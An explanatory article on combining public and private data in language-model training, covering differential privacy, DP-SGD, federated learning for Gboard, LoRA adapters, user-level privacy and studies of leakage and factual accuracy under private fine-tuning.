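# Combining public and private data in language model training

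## Public data, private data and the tools for training on both

Developers can train language models on public or private text. Public text, such as web pages and open datasets, is plentiful and easy to use. Private text, such as messages, emails and medical notes, is often much closer to what a model will handle in practice, but developers need to protect the privacy of the people in it. Combining public and private data means training one model on both, in some order or mixture, so that the model gets as much of its general training as possible from public text and the rest of what it needs from private text.

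Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, shows why developers want both public and private data. The app contains a small language model, with about six million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that suggests the next word as someone types. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on C4, a public collection of more than 360 million passages from web pages, and tested it on real typing. It guessed the next word correctly 11.8% of the time in the United States and 4.4% of the time in India. This is unsurprising, since C4 includes text that people rarely send each other, such as railway timetables and clothing catalogue copy. After about 1,100 rounds of further training on what users type, under a formal privacy guarantee, accuracy in the United States reached 17%.

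Training on typing data alone works, but slowly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, found that a model already trained on web text could reach a given accuracy in about 1,000 fewer rounds. Each round occupies thousands of phones and slightly weakens the privacy guarantee. It seems wasteful to use those rounds to teach a model that "thank" often comes before "you", when it could learn this from almost any web page.

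### What makes data public or private

In this field, public data is data treated as needing no privacy protection during training. Private data must be protected during training, or may not leave the device or institution that holds it. In *Synthetic and federated*, for instance, Xu and Zhang (2025) count what users generate inside apps as private, and accessible web data and the models trained on it as public. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) describe public data as data "that can be treated as non-sensitive".

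These definitions depend on how data is handled, so the same text can count as public or private. Anyone can read the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and Xu and colleagues used its posts as a public dataset in simulations to choose some of their Gboard settings. In *Can Public Large Language Models Help Private Cross-device Federated Learning?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated posts from the same forum as private, with each forum member standing in for the owner of a phone. Conversely, Chen and colleagues treated two collections of chest X-rays as public. Critics dispute whether even web text should be called public, but the privacy calculations below assume the label is correct.

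### Training a language model and scoring it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text x₁, …, x_T the quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

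summed over all positions t. Pretraining does this on a large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained model on a smaller collection closer to the intended use. The two often share the same loss, and the main difference is in the data.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty is about that of an even choice among 20 tokens, so lower is better. Perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top guess is right. The Gboard researchers count whole words, while Wang and colleagues count word pieces, which are often easier to guess because the beginning of a word helps predict the rest. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

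For tasks such as finding drug names in clinical notes, researchers usually report F1, which combines precision (P, the fraction of marked items that are correct) with recall (R, the fraction of correct items that the model marked). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose a note contains 16 drug names and the model marks 10 phrases, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62.

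### Differential privacy

Models can memorize their training data. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) reviews work in which attackers extracted personal information from trained models. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, and so how much anyone could infer about that record from the model.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

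Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained model. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If both ε and δ were zero, the output could not depend on the data, so the model would learn nothing from it.

Wang and colleagues trained models at privacy budgets of ε = 1.77 and ε = 18.71. Leaving δ aside, including one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 5.9 at the smaller budget and about 130 million at the larger one. The larger bound hardly constrains anything, though actual leakage may be far below it. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, put the usual range in deep learning at ε ≤ 10, compared with less than 1 for simple database statistics.

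The term δ is slack in the guarantee. It would technically permit an algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, so researchers keep it very small (Wang and colleagues use one in a million). Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the common methods based on Gaussian noise don't fail this badly, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when they miss the stated ε. The Gboard papers mostly state their guarantees on a related scale called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where smaller values again mean stronger privacy. Xu and colleagues convert a zCDP value of 0.89 to ε = 9.01 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

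The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. Under example-level privacy, a record is one training example, such as one message. If someone mentions a diagnosis in 200 messages, removing one leaves 199 others, so a guarantee about single messages protects that person much less than it seems to. The guarantee extends to groups of records but weakens as the group grows. When δ is zero, the ε for a group of 200 records is 200 times the ε for one. User-level privacy treats everything one person contributed as a single record, which is stricter but reduces accuracy more. Gboard treats each device's data as a record, which is equivalent to user-level privacy only for people who own one device.

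Ponomareva and colleagues stress that differential privacy deals with anonymization, not with consent or with who can access the raw data. A company could copy everyone's messages to its servers, train with a small ε, and still satisfy the definition.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It computes a gradient for each example in a batch, a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then averages these vectors and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) changed this procedure to limit how far any single example could move the model, and added noise to hide the remaining influence.

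In their version, DP-SGD, each example enters the batch at random with a fixed probability. The algorithm computes each example's gradient separately and clips it: if the gradient is longer than a limit C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C, and otherwise leaves it alone. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divides by the batch size L:

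noisy gradient = (1/L) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise).

The optimizer moves the parameters along the negative of this vector. Clipping makes the guarantee possible because it ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.

With a clipping norm of 1, a noise multiplier of 1 and a model with a million parameters, the noise has a million independent entries of typical size 1, so its length is about √1,000,000 = 1,000. Dividing by a batch size of 1,000 reduces that to about 1. The averaged gradient also has a length of at most 1, and it reaches that length only if all 1,000 clipped gradients have length 1 and point in exactly the same direction, which doesn't happen with real examples. The noise is therefore about as long as the largest possible averaged gradient and usually longer than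 the actual one.

Training still works because the noise scatters over a million directions. Its typical size along the direction of the true gradient is only 0.001, and over many steps the random parts largely cancel while the consistent part adds up. The ratio of noise to the largest possible signal is σ√d/L, where σ is the noise multiplier, d is the number of parameters and L is the batch size. A hundred times more parameters therefore raises the ratio tenfold, and a larger batch lowers it. Xu and colleagues saw the effect of batch size on Gboard, using a related algorithm that also clips and adds noise. Training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 reached about the same accuracy as training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, because the ratio of noise to batch size was nearly the same. The larger setting is far more private but needs thirteen times as many phones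 per round.

Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the total must be tracked across the run. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound on that total. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the data in each batch, the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34 and theirs gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training is identical in both cases and only the proof differs, so budgets from papers of different years may not be directly comparable.

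### Why public training steps cost no privacy

Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm keeps the same privacy guarantee, provided it doesn't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. A developer can continue training a privately trained model on web pages, compress it, or use it to rank public documents without changing ε.

Public training before private training also adds no privacy loss, because the starting weights contain nothing from the private data. Public steps between private ones add none either. The standard accounting already allows each private step to depend on the results of earlier private steps, so training on public text in between makes no difference.

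The condition about not touching the private data again is easier to break than it looks. If developers try ten public datasets and keep the one that scores best on private test data, their choice reveals a little about that data, so strict privacy accounting would include it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their Gboard guarantees leave out a modest amount of such tuning. A vocabulary built from users' text can also leak private information, which is one reason Wang and colleagues took theirs from a public model.

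Parallel composition is another rule that saves privacy budget. Two private computations on the same records use the sum of their budgets under the simplest accounting, but on separate records they use only the larger of the two. Chen and colleagues apply this by setting aside part of their private data to learn which public datasets are most useful, and fine-tuning on the rest. With ε = 2 for each part, the total is 2 rather than 4, though less private data remains for fine-tuning. Under user-level privacy, all of one person's records must also be on the same side of the split.

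### Federated learning

In federated learning, the devices or institutions that hold the data do part of the training. Each participant is called a client, and the standard algorithm is federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a few steps and sends back the change in the parameters, called the update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and starts the next round. Wang and colleagues simulated 1,600 rounds with 100 clients in each. Gboard's rounds typically involve 6,500 phones, which join only while they are charging and on an unmetered network. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an early account of Google's system, describes live tests in which Gboard's federated model beat both a model based on counts of short word sequences and a neural network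 trained on a server.

If clients train for many steps before reporting back, their copies of the model diverge, which is called client drift. For example, a nurse's phone and a teenager's phone train on different text, and the average of their two models may work less well for everyone than a model trained on the pooled text. Taking fewer local steps reduces drift but requires more rounds of communication.

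Federated averaging on its own provides no differential privacy. The raw text stays on the phone, but the updates and the finished model both depend on it. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the federated training of the next-word model in Google's Gboard. They recovered, with high accuracy, the words that a user had typed, along with much of their order. Small batches and locally added noise did not prevent the attack. (Noise provides differential privacy only if it is scaled to a bound on each contribution.) Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many updates, protects the individual updates but does not limit what the sum or the final model reveals. Xu and Zhang reported in July 2025 that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now combines federated learning with differential privacy.

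The natural way to combine federated learning with differential privacy is to apply DP-SGD to clients, clipping each client's whole update and adding noise to the sum. This gives user-level protection. But the strong guarantees for DP-SGD rely on picking participants uniformly at random, which a server can't do when phones' availability depends on when their owners charge them. Xu and colleagues therefore used DP-FTRL (FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader"), which needs no random selection.

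DP-FTRL adds noise to running sums of the updates. After 1,000 rounds, the model depends on the sum of all 1,000 updates. If each round added an independent draw of noise, that sum would contain noise about √1,000 ≈ 32 times the size of a single draw. The tree version of DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more consecutive rounds, and assembles each running sum from at most ten blocks. Each update is in about ten blocks, so each draw must be roughly three times larger, but the total noise is only about 10 times the size of one of the original draws, rather than 32.

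DP-FTRL requires limits on how often a phone takes part in training and how many rounds pass before it can return, instead of random selection. Gboard enforces these limits with a timer on the phone, set to between two and six days for the models that Xu and colleagues describe. A longer wait was the main reason the privacy guarantee for their Spanish model improved from a zCDP value of 0.81 to 0.35.

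Federated learning normally keeps training data on the phone, but Google's newest system uploads it in encrypted form. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones send the encrypted text to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt the text. Because the server holds all the uploads before training begins, it can space out each phone's participation evenly. For one English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of appearances per phone from 8 to 3 and the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16. In a live test, the resulting keyboard model matched the production model on typing speed and corrections while using a third of the production model's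 privacy budget. The protection depends partly on the hardware, which has known weaknesses, and so far Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters.

### Adapters for larger models

Noise and communication both grow with the number of parameters being trained, a serious obstacle for models with billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces both by training very few parameters. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps it fixed and trains two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product it adds to the fixed weights. These thin matrices, called the adapter, contain 65,536 numbers, so a client has 256 times less to send, and by the formula above the noise vector is 16 times shorter. An adapter can make only limited changes, so the fixed model must already be good, which in practice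 means pretraining it on public data.

### The possible orders

Since public steps are free in privacy terms, a developer can put them almost anywhere. Researchers have mostly tried three arrangements.

| Order | What happens | Where the privacy budget goes |
|---|---|---|
| Public, then private | Public pretraining, sometimes followed by a further public stage on text from the target field, then private training | The private stage at the end |
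| Private, public, private | A short private stage, a public stage on text chosen with the help of the partly trained model, then more private training | Both private stages, under one total |
| Alternating | Public and private steps take turns throughout training | Every private step |

The last column applies only to training with differential privacy. Federated training without differential privacy can follow any of these orders, but it has no privacy budget or guarantee.

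The public stage in the middle of the second row is called "public mid-training", an unfortunate name because most writing on language models uses "mid-training" to mean a late phase of ordinary pretraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialized text, such as code or mathematics, into the general data. *ReMiT* (2026) adds a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that falls quickly to almost zero. Neither definition involves private data. Wang and colleagues use the term for a public stage between two stages of private federated learning, and their usage may well be older. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the general term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, but in April of that year Wu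 and colleagues were already discussing Wang's "mid-training approach" as an option for Gboard.

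## Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning

The simplest and most common way to combine public and private data is to take a model pretrained on public text, choose which of its weights to train, and run DP-SGD on the private text until the privacy budget runs out.

Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, tried this on a very small scale. They used the Brown corpus, about 690,000 tokens of general English, as public data and 10,000 Reddit comments as private data. The model was a simple network that predicted each word from the previous 20. Private training on the Reddit comments alone produced nothing usable at any setting they tried. A model trained only on the Brown corpus had a perplexity of 1,585 on Reddit, and private fine-tuning at ε = 9.75 lowered this to 1,473.

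These scores are very poor. OpenAI's GPT-2, a much larger public model, reached 45 when fine-tuned on the same comments without privacy. Reducing the noise until ε was 107 didn't help the small network, which suggests that something other than noise was limiting its performance. But the experiment showed that public pretraining could allow some progress in a private run that had otherwise failed completely.

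### What public pretraining is worth

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that larger pretrained models and training settings suited to noisy gradients give much better results. Its experiments on the E2E dataset allow a direct comparison of private training with and without pretraining. E2E has about 42,000 examples, each pairing a small table of facts about a restaurant with a written description. The model has to write the description from the table. BLEU scores the result from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human-written descriptions.

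The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 125 million parameters. Li and colleagues started it either from its public weights or from random ones.

| Starting point and weights trained | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, all weights | 61.52 | 63.19 | 69.46 |
| Pretrained, LoRA | 58.15 | 63.39 | 69.68 |
| Pretrained, prefix tuning | 47.77 | 49.26 | 68.85 |
| Random, all weights | 15.46 | 24.25 | 65.73 |

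With all weights trained privately at ε = 8, pretraining raised the score by 38.94 points, from 24.25 to 63.19. Without privacy, it raised the score by only 3.73 points, from 65.73 to 69.46. Private training lowered the score by 6.27 points with pretraining and by 41.48 points without it.

The gain from pretraining is ten times larger under privacy partly because E2E is easy. Its descriptions are short and formulaic, and without noise, 42,000 of them are almost enough to learn the task from scratch. The same study also tested DART, a harder dataset with tables on many subjects. On ROUGE-L, a related measure of word overlap, pretraining added 32.9 points at ε = 8 and 18.9 points without privacy. Pretraining therefore helped more under privacy on both datasets, but how much more depended heavily on the task.

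One explanation is that noise does most harm early in training, and a pretrained model is already past that stage. Pretraining also seems to outweigh the disadvantage of size. Since the noise grows with the number of parameters, researchers expected the noise to harm larger models more, but Li and colleagues found the opposite on every task they tried. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2024; first presented in 2022) reports the same result on DART with three sizes of GPT-2. The private BLEU score rose from 42.0 for the smallest model to 43.8 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the loss due to privacy shrank slightly, from 5.1 points to 4.3.

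### Choosing which weights to train

Training fewer weights means less total noise, which is a reason to use adapters such as LoRA, but the number of trained weights doesn't alone determine how well a method works. In the E2E table, LoRA trained about 150,000 weights and did about as well at ε = 8 as training all 125 million. Prefix tuning, which learns extra vectors that the model processes alongside the input, trained about 10 million weights and did far worse than either.

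Yu and colleagues at first found that training a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, worked much better than full fine-tuning. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA reached 83.5% at ε = 6.7 and full fine-tuning only 53.1%, both on the 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa-Base. Most of this gap came from settings that were poorly suited to full fine-tuning. When they switched to the settings of Li and colleagues, the average gap over four tasks fell to within three points. LoRA's savings in memory and time are more dependable. On RoBERTa-Large, it used 6.1 GB of memory and took 271 seconds per pass through one dataset, compared with 27.9 GB and 715 seconds for full fine-tuning.

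Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, compared the methods with only 1,024 private training examples. On RoBERTa-Large, LoRA averaged 1.7 points below full fine-tuning at ε = 1 and 0.9 points above it at ε = 10. On OPT-350M, a model of similar size, LoRA lost at every budget, by 7.3 points at ε = 10. They explain the trade-off with a bound on the loss after one noisy step. The harm from noise grows in proportion to

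d · σ² · C²,

where d is the number of trained weights, σ the noise multiplier and C the clipping limit. Freezing weights reduces d, but it also throws away whatever those weights could have learned.

Their own method chooses whole layers to train. Comparing layers on the private data would use up privacy budget, so they first use ε = 0.3 to generate private synthetic examples, then test the candidate layers on those without using any more. This beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 2.4 points on average. With so few training examples and two fairly old models, it's hard to know how far the advantage generalizes, but the comparison is a reason not to treat LoRA as a universal default.

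### Clipping, batch size and noise

Li and colleagues found that private fine-tuning works best with larger batches and higher learning rates than ordinary fine-tuning uses, and that copying the ordinary settings makes the model perform much worse than it could. Their default run on E2E used batches of 1,024 examples, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes through the data, or about 410 updates.

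They set the clipping limit C to 0.1, low enough to clip almost every gradient. The noise is proportional to C, so a limit far above the typical gradient length adds noise for no benefit. After clipping, nearly every gradient has the same length, but each example still contributes a direction. The small gradients don't lead to small steps, because their optimizer, a private version of the standard method Adam, rescales each parameter's updates.

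The developer chooses ε, δ, the batch size B and the number of passes through the data, and the privacy accounting then gives the required noise multiplier σ. Larger batches need a larger σ, because each example is more likely to take part in any given step. If the number of passes stays the same, however, σ grows only with about the square root of B over a wide range of batch sizes. Quadrupling the batch therefore doubles σ, and the noise in the averaged gradient, which is proportional to σ/B, falls by half, but the model takes only a quarter as many steps. Keeping the number of steps the same instead requires more computation, but Li and colleagues found that larger batches then almost always gave better results. The square-root rule underestimates the noise needed for very small batches.

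Clipping each example separately takes a lot of memory. In GPT-2, the gradients of ten examples for the word-embedding layer alone occupy about 1.5 GB. Li and colleagues avoid storing them with a method they call ghost clipping. To clip a gradient, a program needs only its length, and for a linear layer it can compute that length from quantities it already has. If a text has tokens 1 to T, with layer inputs a₁, …, a_T and gradients g₁, …, g_T at the layer's outputs, then

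squared gradient length = Σₖ Σₗ (aₖ · aₗ)(gₖ · gₗ).

For a text of 100 tokens, this takes two tables of 10,000 numbers each, while the embedding gradient has about 38 million entries. The program then scales each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which gives the sum of clipped gradients directly. Memory use is close to that of ordinary training, but the second pass adds computation.

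How a developer phrases the task can also affect accuracy. Models like RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, but developers usually make them classify text by adding a new, untrained layer that outputs a category. Li and colleagues instead had the model complete "It is ___" after a film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". With RoBERTa-Base at ε = 8, this raised accuracy from 85.9% to 92.1%, presumably because private training no longer had to build a classifier from random weights.

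### Accounting for the budget

Li and colleagues report ε = 8 for their full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on E2E, a safe upper bound from a standard accounting method. A tighter numerical method gives about 6.98 for the same run. Yu and colleagues used the same amounts of noise as an earlier study that reported ε = 8, but they reported 6.7, mainly because of improved accounting.

Privacy accounting usually leaves out some steps. Li and colleagues chose their settings on E2E and reused almost all of them on the other datasets, so tuning barely affects the guarantees for those datasets, but the privacy loss from tuning on E2E is not counted. Yu and colleagues shuffled their data into batches, although their privacy calculation assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. They describe this as a mild discrepancy.

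### Open and closed models

DP-SGD needs access to a model's weights, which the providers of closed commercial models don't give, so several research groups have tried to adapt these models through prompts instead. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compared four such methods with private fine-tuning of open models.

In DP-ICL, a company divides its private examples into about 100 separate groups and puts each group in its own prompt. The closed model answers each question once per prompt, and the company releases a noisy vote over the answers. Any one example can change only one vote, so the person asking learns little about that example. But the model's provider receives the private examples in the prompts.

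Three of the four methods expose private examples to the provider in this way. The fourth, DP-OPT, writes a differentially private prompt on the company's own computers and sends the provider that prompt instead of the examples. But this requires a capable open model, which the company could have fine-tuned directly. All four methods also send the provider every question that users ask, and differential privacy for the training data does not protect those questions. If the company runs an open model on its own hardware, it reveals neither the examples nor the questions to an outside provider.

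Hanke and colleagues estimated the costs at ε = 8 for judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and for summarizing chat conversations (SAMSum).

| Task | Model and method | Provider sees | Score | Training | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GPT-4 Turbo, DP-ICL | Examples and queries | 95.9% | $0 | $138.00 |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B, private LoRA | Nothing | 96.0% | $27.60 | $0.78 |
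| SAMSum | GPT-3 Davinci, DP-ICL | Examples and queries | 31.8 ROUGE-L | $0 | $665.91 |
| SAMSum | BART-Large, private LoRA | Nothing | 39.1 ROUGE-L | $3.63 | $0.80 |

BART-Large's summarization result is somewhat inflated because the model had already had public training on a different summarization dataset. Pythia 410M, an open model of about the same size without that training, scored 33.0 at a cost of a few dollars. GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger closed model, scored roughly the same, 33.4, at a cost of $3,419.

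The closed models in this comparison are now badly out of date and prices have changed since 2024, so the cost gap could be quite different today. Better models and lower prices wouldn't remove the exposure to the provider, because it follows from how the methods work.

### Protecting people instead of single examples

Most of the results so far are for example-level privacy, which is much weaker for people who contributed many examples. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, studied the problem with about 240,000 emails from the energy company Enron, treating each sender as one person. The median sender wrote two of the emails and the busiest wrote 5,049. Under the simplest rule, a guarantee of ε = 8 for single emails becomes ε = 40,392 for the busiest sender, which is no protection at all. (Kerrigan and colleagues get this conversion backwards. They divide ε by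 the number of sentences a person contributed, when they should multiply.)

One of the two main remedies is group privacy, in which the developer keeps at most k examples per person, trains with ordinary DP-SGD, and adds enough noise to cover a group of k examples. Keeping more examples per person gives the model more varied text but requires more noise. On the Enron emails, k = 5 worked best at ε = 1 and k = 10 at ε = 8.

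At each step of user-wise DP-SGD, the developer picks people at random, averages the gradients of a few examples from each person, clips each average, and adds noise to their sum. Private federated learning treats clients similarly, but here the developer holds all the text and can choose what to take from each person. Chua and colleagues got the best results by joining all of a person's emails and drawing random stretches from the combined text.

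When the smallest GPT-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA at ε = 8, user-wise DP-SGD reached a perplexity of 28.3 on the Enron emails and group privacy reached 28.5. Without privacy, perplexity was about 18.6, so privacy raised it by nearly 10 points, far more than the 0.2 difference between the two methods. At ε = 1, perplexity was above 33 with both methods.

A more elaborate algorithm should need less noise when different people's gradients are close together. Chua and colleagues found that it helps only if the gradients lie within about a tenth of the clipping limit of each other, and in their data the spread was about as large as the limit. Their other findings mostly agree with those of a concurrent study by Charles and colleagues, which used a 350-million-parameter model with Stack Overflow posts and news text. According to a summary in *Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024), that study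 found that sampling by user had the clearest advantage when the privacy requirement is strict or computing power is plentiful.

### Fine-tuning twice

Public pretraining text often differs from the private text, so the model still has a lot to learn during private fine-tuning. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi et al., 2022) proposes a way to narrow this gap without additional public data. A program first replaces sensitive parts of the private text, such as names and phone numbers, with placeholders. The developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on this redacted text without noise, then fine-tunes it again on the original text with DP-SGD. In the first stage, the model learns the field's vocabulary and style without the accuracy loss that noise causes, so in the second it only has to learn what the redaction removed.

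This variant, called selective differential privacy, protects only the parts of a record that the program marked as sensitive, whereas ordinary differential privacy protects the whole record. The model learns from the redacted text without protection, even though that text isn't public. If a clinical note says that the only beekeeper in a village has a rare disease, removing the name may not hide the patient's identity. The program can also miss sensitive text. Shi and colleagues proposed ways to handle imperfect detection, but the method still depends on someone deciding in advance which words are sensitive.

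### Results on newer models

Private fine-tuning is nearly as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on classification tasks. Yu and colleagues reached 87.8% on MNLI with RoBERTa-Large at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. Such results could be inflated if the pretraining text included the test datasets. Hanke and colleagues checked this with Pythia 6.9B, whose pretraining data is public and contains none of their classification datasets. With private LoRA, it averaged 89.4% over four tasks, close to Vicuna 7B's 90.3%, so leaked test data probably doesn't explain the high scores.

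Larger models can also be privately fine-tuned. Hanke and colleagues privately fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 45 billion parameters, at an estimated training cost of $58, and it produced their best summaries. Yu and colleagues mention work from 2023 on privately fine-tuning GPT-3.

Even so, many studies from 2025 and 2026 use models that are small or several years old. One reason is cost. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) uses the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for its private training experiments because DP-SGD on anything larger was too expensive for the researchers. Another reason is that careful experiments require knowing what was in the pretraining data, which most developers of newer models don't disclose.

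Researchers can at least use these small models to test how much private fine-tuning leaks. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training set, so guessing scores 0.5. On the fine-tuned Llama model at ε = 10, every attack scored close to 0.5.

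*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found more leakage with a stronger attack, mainly on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. At ε = 8, the average AUC was 0.73 when the private text differed from the pretraining text and 0.78 when it resembled it. LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning in both cases. If leakage does rise with similarity, that is a problem for this approach, since a developer would normally want the pretraining text to be as similar to the private text as possible.

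The scores at the strictest budget, ε = 0.1, give some reason for doubt, however. Differential privacy limits the AUC at that budget to about 0.525 on average, yet Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64. Unless the training or the accounting has an error, something other than leakage from private training must account for part of these scores, perhaps a difference between the groups of texts in the test. The same cause may also affect the scores at ε = 8.

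### What private fine-tuning does to facts

Perplexity and word overlap are poor measures of whether a model's statements are true. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data ends in 2020. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 newer articles on AI and 231 newer articles on science. The privacy guarantee covered individual 512-token passages. They then had the model write the newer articles from their titles. FactScore, an automatic method, split each result into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

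| Training of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy on older Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

Private training lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.1 points compared with ordinary training on the same articles. All the differences were statistically significant except for AI articles at ε = 16. Five graduate students also rated claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles with higher FactScores, they found that the source text supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the model at ε = 16. The privately trained models often had better perplexity despite making more false claims, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would miss the problem.

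Ramesh and colleagues conclude that private training increases hallucination, but the second row of the table suggests a milder reading. The model in that row learned to write in the style of Wikipedia but never saw the new articles, and it was slightly less accurate than the private models. Compared with that model, the private models lost no accuracy and learned a few new facts, though far fewer than ordinary training taught. A model asked to write an article will write one whether or not it knows the facts, and will make up what it doesn't know.

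They also tested how often a fact must appear before a privately trained model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them, even after 900 appearances. The privacy guarantee only hides single examples, so it doesn't require repeated facts to go unlearned. The model failed to learn them because the noise was too large relative to the signal. The thresholds may be lower in practice, because the dataset had only 580 statements per pass, and a larger one would allow larger batches with relatively less noise.

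Models retained knowledge from public pretraining much better. On 250 older articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, accuracy did not differ significantly between private and ordinary fine-tuning. Private pretraining was far more harmful. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained only privately (at ε = 2), scored 39.5 on the science articles, while the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size scored 50.4. GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on those articles, scored 39.1. Developers who need a model to state facts reliably should therefore try to include those facts in the public pretraining data and use private fine-tuning mainly for style and vocabulary.

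## Splitting pretraining between public and private data

In the experiments above, private training began after a model had learned from a very large amount of public web text. Some developers may not want to rely on that text, because web pages contain personal details that people never agreed to have used for training. They might instead have a small collection of clearly public text, such as text from people who gave consent, and a much larger collection that needs protection. They could use the public text at the start of pretraining, at the end, or in every step, and they would want to know how little of it is enough.

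*Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) describes two simple alternatives that are useful baselines for any method that combines public and private data. One is to discard the private data and train on the public data without noise. The other is to treat all the data as private and train on it with differential privacy. Most experiments on where to use public data in training involve images or speech, and few involve text.

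### Why the start of training may matter most

Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) propose in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* that training has two phases. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the parameters. This landscape has many valleys, or basins, some deeper than others. In the first phase, training moves from a random starting point into one of the basins. In the second, it moves down to the bottom of that basin.

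Noise should do more harm in the first phase. Near a random starting point, the gradient toward a good basin may be small, so noise can easily push the model toward a worse one, and later training may never get it out. Optimization is much easier inside a basin, where the loss landscape is roughly bowl-shaped. Noise still moves the model around near the bottom, but each new gradient pulls it back.

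If this is right, even a little public data should help a lot at the start, since noise-free gradients from a few examples may be enough to find a good basin. Private data is more useful afterwards, because there is more of it and it is closer to the intended use. The hypothesis would also explain why pretraining helped private training much more than non-private training on the E2E restaurant descriptions.

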